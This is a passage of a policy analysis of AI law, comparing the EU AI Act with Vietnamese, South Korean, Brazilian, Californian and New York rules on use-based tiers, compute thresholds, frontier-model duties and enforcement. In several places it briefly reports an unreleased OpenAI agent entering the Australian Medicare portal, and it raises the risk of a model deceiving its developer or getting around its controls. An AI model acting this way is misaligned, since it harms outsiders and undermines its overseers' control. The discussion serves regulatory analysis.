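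Under Vietnam's law, deployers inherit the provider's classification of a system and must work with the provider to reclassify it if they modify or integrate it in a way that raises the risk. A small company may struggle to get this help from a foreign developer with millions of customers.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights makes a related complaint that existing British law places most of the responsibility on the people who use AI systems and little on those who design them. It recommends giving every company in the supply chain duties that vary with its role and the seriousness of the risk. This would probably suit general-purpose models better, since a hospital could be responsible for its hiring process and a developer for the model's training.

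The hospital's lack of access matters less for some risks than for others. Without access to the model, the hospital can still test for discrimination by giving the chatbot pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age or name and comparing the rankings. It can stop using the chatbot if the results are bad. It is much less likely to discover that an agent will sometimes enter other people's computers, because it would first have to think of testing for that.

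### Models that never go on sale

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on a provider placing a system on the market or putting it into service. Putting a system into service includes the provider's own use of it, so a developer that screened its job applicants with an unreleased model could have high-risk duties. But most of what AI researchers do with such a model, including writing code and running experiments, is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models may not cover unreleased models, because the definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as Kaminski and Selbst note.

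Product-safety law reasonably applies only once a product is ready for sale or use, because a faulty lift still in the factory can hurt only the people there, and workplace safety law protects them. But a model with internet access can affect outsiders while its developer is still testing it, as the Medicare agent did. According to Information Age, that agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A law that applies only from the point of sale may therefore exempt a model when it has the fewest restrictions.

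Requiring a full conformity assessment before each experiment on an unreleased model would delay safety research, because researchers sometimes need to run a model without its safeguards to find out what it can do. A better rule might require developers who connect an unreleased model to outside networks to limit its access and monitor its actions. That rule would depend on what the model can reach, so it would not be a use-based tier.

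Of the three laws, Vietnam's has the clearest basis for covering an unreleased model. It expressly covers research and development, and its incident duties explicitly bind developers. It might not cover a model running in California that entered a Vietnamese server, since it applies to foreign companies only if they take part in AI activities in Vietnam. Where the law does apply, most of its incident duties begin only after something has gone wrong.

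### The case for regulating uses

Use-based tiers are still reasonable because many harms depend on context. A list that ranks people by physical stamina is harmless in a running club but may be unlawful when an employer uses it to fill an office job. Testing the underlying model could not distinguish these uses, because the output might be identical.

The organisation that uses a system also knows things its developer cannot. The hospital knows which qualifications its nurses need, who usually applies, and whether the recruiter reads the rejected applications. It can change the job description or give the recruiter more time. A developer with customers in every industry can't do this for each of them, and a rule that made the developer solely responsible would give the hospital little reason to make such changes.

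Rules about uses also cover systems that have no remarkable abilities. A hiring formula that deducts points for gaps in employment will disadvantage many mothers, even if it runs in a spreadsheet. Rules that applied only to the most capable models would miss it. A rejected applicant has the same interest in fair treatment whether the employer used a spreadsheet or a frontier model, so one rule for both makes sense. Such a rule may also last longer, because employers will still be hiring people when today's models are obsolete.

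The Act's high-risk requirements fit these risks fairly well. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides the requirements into 87 obligations and identifies 27 that directly address a source of risk specific to AI. Eleven of the 27 concern data, including data that is biased, incomplete or unrepresentative, and eight concern human oversight, including people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Flawed data and excessive trust are important causes of unfair decisions in hiring and lending.

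A bank's security team and a thief planning a cyberattack may ask a model for the same help. A defender of use-based tiers could point out that only the thief intends a crime, which is why criminal law punishes the thief. But the developer often cannot tell the two apart, and a regulator learns which was which only after the attack, when a use-based rule can still assign blame but can no longer prevent the harm.

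The Joint Committee on Human Rights seems to accept both sides of the argument, since the bill it wants would set risk levels for systems and for models. The best conclusion is probably that use-based tiers are still necessary for decisions about people, but legislators should not expect them to control what a model can do.

### The trouble with a closed list

A law can regulate uses without listing them in advance. The EU instead chose a closed list of typical dangerous uses, so that nobody has to assess each system from scratch. This makes the law more predictable, but the list also covers some systems that pose little danger and misses some dangerous ones.

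The list covers some harmless tools and omits some dangerous ones. Software that finds duplicate records or improves the wording of a document may fall within a listed use simply because of where an organisation uses it, and its provider then has to claim an exception. An AI system that advises patients may affect their health without legally being a medical device, in which case its provider usually has no high-risk duties. The duties rise so steeply at the edge of the tier that a small difference in classification can matter a great deal to a company.

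The choice of uses also rests on limited evidence. The Commission acknowledged when it prepared the proposal that reliable evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultation. Parliament and the Council later added uses with little explanation. Such a list unavoidably involves political judgement, which gives a country that copies it less reason to assume that it identifies the greatest dangers.

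The main weakness of use-based tiers for general-purpose models is that the Act requires a provider to set up a risk-management system only after its system has qualified as high-risk. Providers therefore have to look for new dangers mainly in systems that legislators already considered dangerous. Even if a chatbot developed a serious and unexpected ability, the tiers would not require its maker to look for it.

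Assessing each system individually would correct some of these errors, but would work less well for a chatbot that people use for thousands of different tasks a day. It would also be easier to manipulate than a fixed list, because companies would have more influence over their own classification. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose a method of measuring risk that puts their systems in a lower tier. They found that EU institutions had published no specific method for calculating risk, either when the Commission proposed the Act or in later guidelines.

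The maker of a general-purpose model can stay out of the tier even more simply, by describing its product vaguely. The description "an assistant for everyday work", for example, includes none of the listed uses. A regulator could object if the company's advertising showed recruiters using the chatbot, but would have little basis for objecting if the company said nothing about recruitment.

### A departure from the Act's design

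Kaminski and Selbst argue that the Act's focus on purpose "breaks down" for general-purpose systems. They trace the problem to the choice of product-safety law, which treats AI systems like lifts or toys, as products designed and used for a particular purpose. The provisions that negotiators later added for general-purpose models imitate some of the Act's risk concepts but rely on different institutions and enforcement methods.

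The Act's rules for general-purpose models do not fully match its rules for AI systems. Kaminski and Selbst point out that the Act presumes a general-purpose model to be in conformity if its provider follows certain standards, although nothing in the Act requires such a model to pass a conformity assessment. Which authority is in charge can also depend on which rules apply. If the same company makes both a model and the system built on it, the AI Office acts as the market surveillance authority for the system. If another company builds a hiring tool on the model, a national authority generally supervises the tool while the AI Office supervises the model, and a fault in the training data could concern both authorities.

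Kaminski and Selbst are right that the model rules depart from the original design, but this is a weak objection to having them. The legislators had found a product that the tiers could not classify, and stretching the concept of intended purpose to cover it would probably have made the law less clear. The stronger criticism is that the legislators left the boundary between the model rules and the tiers uncertain, which makes it hard to say whether the hospital in the hiring case has any high-risk duties.

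Countries that borrow the EU's law can copy its tiers without its rules for general-purpose models. Vietnam did so more than a year after the EU had adopted those rules. Vietnam's law mentions general-purpose models in its chapter on infrastructure and national capability, as a technology that the state should invest in and develop, but not in its chapter on risk. The legislators therefore knew about these models, but treated them as an industry to promote and left their risks to the general rules.

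### Making every general-purpose system high-risk

The simplest way to regulate a chatbot that can perform a high-risk task is to treat it as high-risk from the start. The Council took a similar approach in its December 2022 position, under which general-purpose systems that might serve a high-risk purpose would have had to meet high-risk requirements once the Commission had adapted those requirements. A provider could have avoided them by excluding, in good faith, every high-risk use in its instructions.

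The remedy would help most with hiring. The chatbot's maker would become the provider of a high-risk system, and the hospital would have the duties of a deployer, which it could perform. But the maker would face requirements that still refer to an intended purpose. It would have to show that its data were suitable without knowing whether the chatbot would be used to select nurses, grade essays or assess loans. It might test a few likely uses and leave the rest unexamined, or produce general statements of little use to the hospital.

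The remedy would also help somewhat in the cyberattack case, because the maker would have to consider foreseeable misuse and reduce the risk. The human oversight requirements would be useful for agents. Schnitzer and colleagues derived 40 sources of risk from the Act's requirements, including the lack of a way to intervene in a system or stop it.

Of the 87 obligations in their study, 40 mainly concern a company's processes and 20 its documentation. None explicitly addresses emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that a system's designers did not plan. A developer could complete much of this paperwork without learning whether its agent would break into a government website. Schnitzer and colleagues caution that their list is a minimum, because providers must also identify other known and foreseeable risks. The four people who classified the obligations were all AI specialists at the same institution,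 and they agreed least about which ones addressed risks specific to AI, so the exact figure of 27 is uncertain.

Classifying general-purpose models as high-risk would sharply expand a tier that the Commission designed for a small minority of AI systems, because so many writing assistants, coding tools and customer-service chatbots run on these models. Regulators would have to divide their attention between a recipe assistant and a system that decides who gets a loan, which is what the tiers were meant to prevent. An exception for providers that exclude high-risk uses would reduce this problem, but many companies would just add the exclusion to their terms of service, and a hospital recruiter could still paste CVs into the model.

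The remedy would do least about internal use. OpenAI had not put the Medicare agent on the market, and labeling its public chatbots high-risk would not have clearly required the company to restrict or monitor an unreleased model that its own researchers were using.

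## Whether added rules for models catch frontier systems

Use-based tiers do little about dangers that come from a model's own abilities, especially before the developer has released the model. The EU, South Korea, California and New York have tried to address part of this problem with duties that apply to the most capable models, whatever people use them for. All four identify these models at least partly by the amount of computation used to train them. New figures from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, suggest that some frontier models fall below the threshold that three of the four have set.

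### The EU's duties for every general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A provider that releases a model under an open-source licence and publishes its weights (the numbers that training produces) is exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

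As a rough test, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can produce text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Most firms that adapt a large model for their own customers will use far less than that.

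### Systemic risk and the 10²⁵ presumption

Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act ties to "high-impact capabilities" and to effects that could spread widely through the EU. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This total includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

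A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission considers factors including the model's size, training data, test results and reach. It presumes a large reach if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. It can also change the threshold by delegated act.

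The provider of a model in this class must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. None of these duties depends on knowing the model's intended purpose, so they avoid the problem that makes the high-risk requirements awkward to apply to a chatbot.

### The Code of Practice and the AI Office's powers

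The Act contains little detail on how to test a frontier model. Independent experts filled in the details in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three chapters, and xAI signed only the one on safety and security.

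Under the safety chapter, a company first writes a framework for managing risk. It must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, the company defines levels of risk, mostly by what the model can do, and decides which levels it will accept. It then tests the model, usually with some outside evaluators, and sends the AI Office a report before release. If the risk is above the acceptable level, the company must reduce it before going ahead.

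The Code therefore brings back risk tiers but bases them on capabilities, which suits general-purpose models. But each company sets its own tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable. Gasiola and colleagues' worry about "risk hacking" applies here too, since a company could place its limits just above the results it expects.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The Act itself only requires reports "without undue delay".

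The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months of enforcement is too little to judge how strict the Office will be.

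The rules are weakest for models that a developer keeps to itself. Signatories of the Code promise to assess risks during development as well as after release, which helps with a model being prepared for market. A model that a company never intends to sell may remain outside the Act altogether.

### What the borrowed laws took

Of the four countries that have enacted risk tiers somewhat like the EU's, only South Korea has added duties for the most capable models.

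| Jurisdiction | Trigger for the heavier model duties | Can a model below the compute figure qualify? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Yes, by designation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ FLOP plus further criteria | No | 30 million won, after a company disobeys an order |
| Brazil (bill) | "Systemic risk", with no compute figure | Not applicable | R$50 million per breach, or up to 2% of Brazilian revenue for companies |
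| Vietnam, Peru, Kazakhstan | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| California | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue over $500 million | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | Same as California | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

South Korea's duties resemble the EU's. A company whose system qualifies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. But the ministry's draft decree took its threshold from the United States, citing the American figure of 10²⁶ operations, which President Biden had used in a 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and California later put the same figure in its own law.

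South Korea also changed how the threshold works. In the EU, a model can qualify through either its training compute or a decision by the Commission. South Korea requires a system to exceed the compute figure and also meet criteria based on the state of the technology and the level of risk. These criteria can therefore exclude systems above the compute figure but cannot bring in a dangerous system below it.

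Brazil's Senate adopted the EU's term "systemic risk" without its numerical threshold. The bill instead defines the term by a general-purpose or generative system's possible effects on fundamental rights. Developers of these systems must carry out a preliminary risk assessment, which the Senate made optional for most other developers. If they find systemic risk, they must document their tests and the remaining risks before commercial release, and publish a summary of the training data. This definition can cover a small but dangerous model, but developers must judge their own systems until regulators write clearer criteria.

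Vietnam's early draft had separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, but the National Assembly passed the law without them. Peru's decree and Kazakhstan's law have no comparable chapter. A likely reason is that none of the three countries has a frontier developer, and their governments may have seen little point in writing duties for companies in California or Beijing. Timing does not explain the omission, because the EU had adopted its model rules before any of the three finished its text.

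### Anthropic's training figures

Developers normally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so legislators chose these thresholds without knowing which models would exceed them. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

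Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation Claude models need, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report. He said a rule based only on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic's training-compute figures include later stages of training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes, so the models do not fall below the threshold merely because those stages were left out.

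The disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations, as another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out in a reply to backslashN. That they did is a guess, but it matters legally because one such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer in California. The company's duties would still cover only the models above the threshold.

It is also unclear how closely other companies resemble Anthropic. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors, although he has no access to their figures. Even if he is right, a threshold that misses the most efficient developer has a serious flaw, because companies that can build a dangerous model with less compute face lighter duties. The laws in South Korea, California and New York would all leave most of Anthropic's 2026 models outside their heavier duties.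 Many of these models may be above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, but Anthropic has said only that some used much less than 10²⁶, so outsiders cannot tell how many.

### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of this improvement. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, then compared each model's position with its training compute. Their equation is:

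C = k log F + b

The parameter k measures how much additional training compute improves a model's capability, and b measures the quality of its training methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b at 0.297. Since exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, a given capability needs roughly a sixth as much compute as the year before.

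Suppose a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the compute required falls sixfold each year. It would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. The South Korean and two American state laws would stop covering a newly trained model with that capability almost immediately, and the EU's presumption would stop covering it after about 15 months.

The central estimate is very uncertain, so the table also shows what happens at other rates that Ho and colleagues found.

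| Yearly efficiency gain | Source of the rate | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Estimate from Meta's Llama 2 models | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 20 months |
| 6 times | Central estimate | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 9 times | Central estimate for the most efficient models | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 months |
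| 20 times | Estimate from Llama 3.1 models | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 9 months |

The full range is from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three families of Llama models, with four models in each. They also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, though they said it might improve faster at large scales. The table is therefore too uncertain to set a date for changing the law, but the threshold falls behind within two years at every rate in the table.

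The benchmarks measure general ability, with more weight on mathematics and reasoning. The compute needed for a particular dangerous skill, such as breaking into networks, might fall faster or slower. A developer can also improve a finished model's performance without adding to its training compute, by giving it better tools or more time on each task.

A company that wanted to avoid regulation could keep its training runs just under the compute limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year on their scale. At that rate, a company that never increased its compute could match the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in three and a half years.

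### Frontier or danger

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which models the law aims to cover. Training budgets are growing, and a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 may be quite ordinary, so a law aimed only at the most advanced models would need to raise its threshold. If the aim is to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall, because more and more companies will be able to afford such a model.

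Legislators have not clearly chosen between regulating the most advanced models and regulating any model that could do serious harm. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests a standard that moves with the frontier, yet it justifies the duties by the harm such models could do. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) is more explicit about the difficulty. It is meant to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it, but its findings include that models behind the frontier may later pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

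The difference matters to countries that borrow these rules. A model that helps an amateur attack a power grid is as dangerous to Peru two years after release as on the first day, even though American regulators may by then be focused on newer models.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that compute is meant to identify the few models worth examining, not to measure danger exactly. Regulators can then look at what those models can do. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, so it can plan its safety work in time. A compute figure is also hard to dispute, unlike a test score, and a threshold spares thousands of small companies from testing models that pose little danger.

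This argument supports the EU's version well, because a provider above the threshold can argue that its model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. It is weaker for the laws in South Korea, California and New York, where a model below the threshold never reaches the second stage. Leaving small models unexamined is safe only if they are rarely dangerous, and Anthropic's figures make that harder to believe.

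Under the EU's second route, the Commission has to find out about a dangerous model before it can designate it, but the provider of a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP has no duty to notify the Commission. Popular models will be easy to notice, but one that a small company sells to a few customers might attract attention only after an incident.

The obvious remedy is a lower compute threshold. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has since June 2026 proposed 10²⁵ FLOP for large AI developers, after describing 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported California's law. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) that this would burden smaller developers and help well-funded laboratories. He says the proposed threshold is about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP he associates with leading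 models.

Anthropic's disclosure, made four days after Sacks spoke on 30 November, undercuts his comparison. If some frontier models use less than 10²⁶, they exceed 10²⁵ by less than a factor of ten. His concern about small companies is reasonable, and Anthropic has an interest in the rules its competitors face. But Anthropic's proposal applies only to large developers, and McCandlish expects the change to affect his own company more than most others.

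### California and New York

The two American laws regulate developers of frontier models directly, without use-based tiers. California's law has been in force since January 2026. Each company with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report when it releases one. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

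New York's RAISE Act started from a different design. Its first version defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computation for training frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That version also covered some smaller models trained on a larger model's output, if the training had cost more than $5 million. This technique, called distillation, is a cheap way to transfer a large model's abilities to a small one.

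Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then replaced most of it with California's text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

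The replacement text (New York State Assembly, 2026) has no rule for distilled models. This is an unfortunate loss, because a distilled model's training compute understates its abilities. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate for much the same reason.

New York changed some of what it copied from California, giving developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a critical safety incident. It also requires large developers to register with a new office in the state's financial regulator and share the office's running costs. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the office opened its registration website in November and that a similar law takes effect in Illinois in 2027. AEI, a Washington think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the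 technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

Both states regulate unreleased models more than the EU does. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its controls. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months. These rules would apply to a model that only the company's own researchers use, if its training compute was high enough.

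However, the duties depend on a narrow definition of catastrophe, which requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directs a chatbot through each step would therefore probably fall outside that part of the definition, however much damage it did.

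Most incidents are also too small to report. OpenAI's agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal hurt nobody, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it under either American law, unless the model had deveived the company to escape its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Vietnam's much vaguer duty to report serious incidents might have covered it. A better threshold would bring more models under the American laws, but most incidents would still be too small to report.

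### Triggers based on capability or on the developer

California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to vote on a new threshold. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. These criteria are useful for comparing triggers in any country.

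Compute does well on the first two but badly on the third, because outsiders overestimated Anthropic's training compute until the company corrected them. A regulator could demand the records, but it first needs a reason to suspect that a model is above the threshold.

A capability trigger is closest to what legislators care about, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law requires testing. Test results also depend on the instructions, tools and computing power that the testers provide. And a single overall score can hide a model's strength in one area. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general score predicted, and worse on one that involved images. A model could similarly be average overall and unusually good at hacking.

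Companies have begun discussing another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so a law based on loss alone could miss much of what makes a model dangerous.

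Lawmakers could also attach duties to the developer. A company's revenue is fairly easy to check, and a company-wide duty would cover all its models, including efficient ones. But the American laws use revenue only to narrow a group already selected by compute. A law that relied on revenue alone would cover a rich company whose models are harmless and miss a start-up with large investors, few sales and a very capable model.

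The most sensible design would probably require large developers to assess all their general-purpose models, at least briefly, and to fully test any model that was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations or showed a dangerous ability in the first assessment. It would also give the regulator the EU's power to designate any other model. This would be more complicated than a single compute threshold, but it would not depend on any one measure remaining accurate.

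### Whether a small regulator can enforce model duties

A country with no frontier developer can easily copy the EU's chapter on general-purpose AI models, but applying it is harder because the people, computers and documents needed are mostly abroad.

This is hard even for New York, a rich state in a country with several frontier developers. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the state's new office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026. The law takes effect a little over three months later. New York can at least charge developers for the office's costs, but if a small country tried this, some developers might leave its market.

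A small regulator can require foreign developers to appoint a local representative, as South Korea does for large ones, and it can collect and read safety reports. Independently testing a frontier model is much harder, because it requires specialists who could earn far more at the companies they would be inspecting. Punishing a developer is harder still. A fine as small as South Korea's would not deter a large developer, and blocking a popular model would hurt every local business that had built on it. If the developer has published the model's weights, ordering it to withdraw the model will not remove copies people have already downloaded.

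It makes sense, then, to rely partly on work done elsewhere. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, Ziosi (2026) expects many governments to want assurance that a model has passed suitable safety tests before deployment, or reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. A developer that has already written a safety framework for California or the EU can send a copy to Vietnam's government at almost no cost.

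Confidential information will be harder to get. California's law lets officials share incident reports with the state's legislature and governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's law lets its office share them with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones, though the office would decide. So a country that has borrowed its AI law can't assume an American regulator will warn it about a dangerous model.

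Both American laws let the state accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, and New York requires developers that use this option to send the state a copy of each report at the same time. Brazil or Vietnam could accept reports made under European rules in the same way. A company that reported an incident to the AI Office would comply with local law by sending the local regulator the same report that day. The regulator would not need anything from Brussels, and it could fine the company for failing to send the copy, which is far easier to prove than inadequate testing.

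Foreign evaluations also have limits. The EU's definition of systemic risk concerns effects on the EU, so the AI Office has no duty to check whether a model endangers Vietnam's electricity grid or responds differently to dangerous requests in Vietnamese. A foreign government may also relax its rules for domestic reasons, as the EU did with its high-risk deadlines. A country that had abolished its own capacity to assess models would then be unable to do the evaluations itself.

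Joint oversight could reduce this dependence. Several recipient countries could pay for one team of evaluators and share its findings, while each government kept the power to act on them. Developers would also be more willing to give the team access to their models because the countries together would be a larger market. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in 2024, is a partial precedent. Its members, which include South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, have tested models together. But the network cannot compel companies to cooperate, and governments that disagree about surveillance or free speech may struggle to agree on what a shared team should test.

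A small regulator can still do some useful testing by itself. Its staff know the local languages, laws and infrastructure better than an evaluator in Brussels or San Francisco, and they can use a public chatbot like any other customer. A few skilled speakers with a list of prompts can check whether a model refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Quechua or Kazakh as in English, without access to the model's weights.
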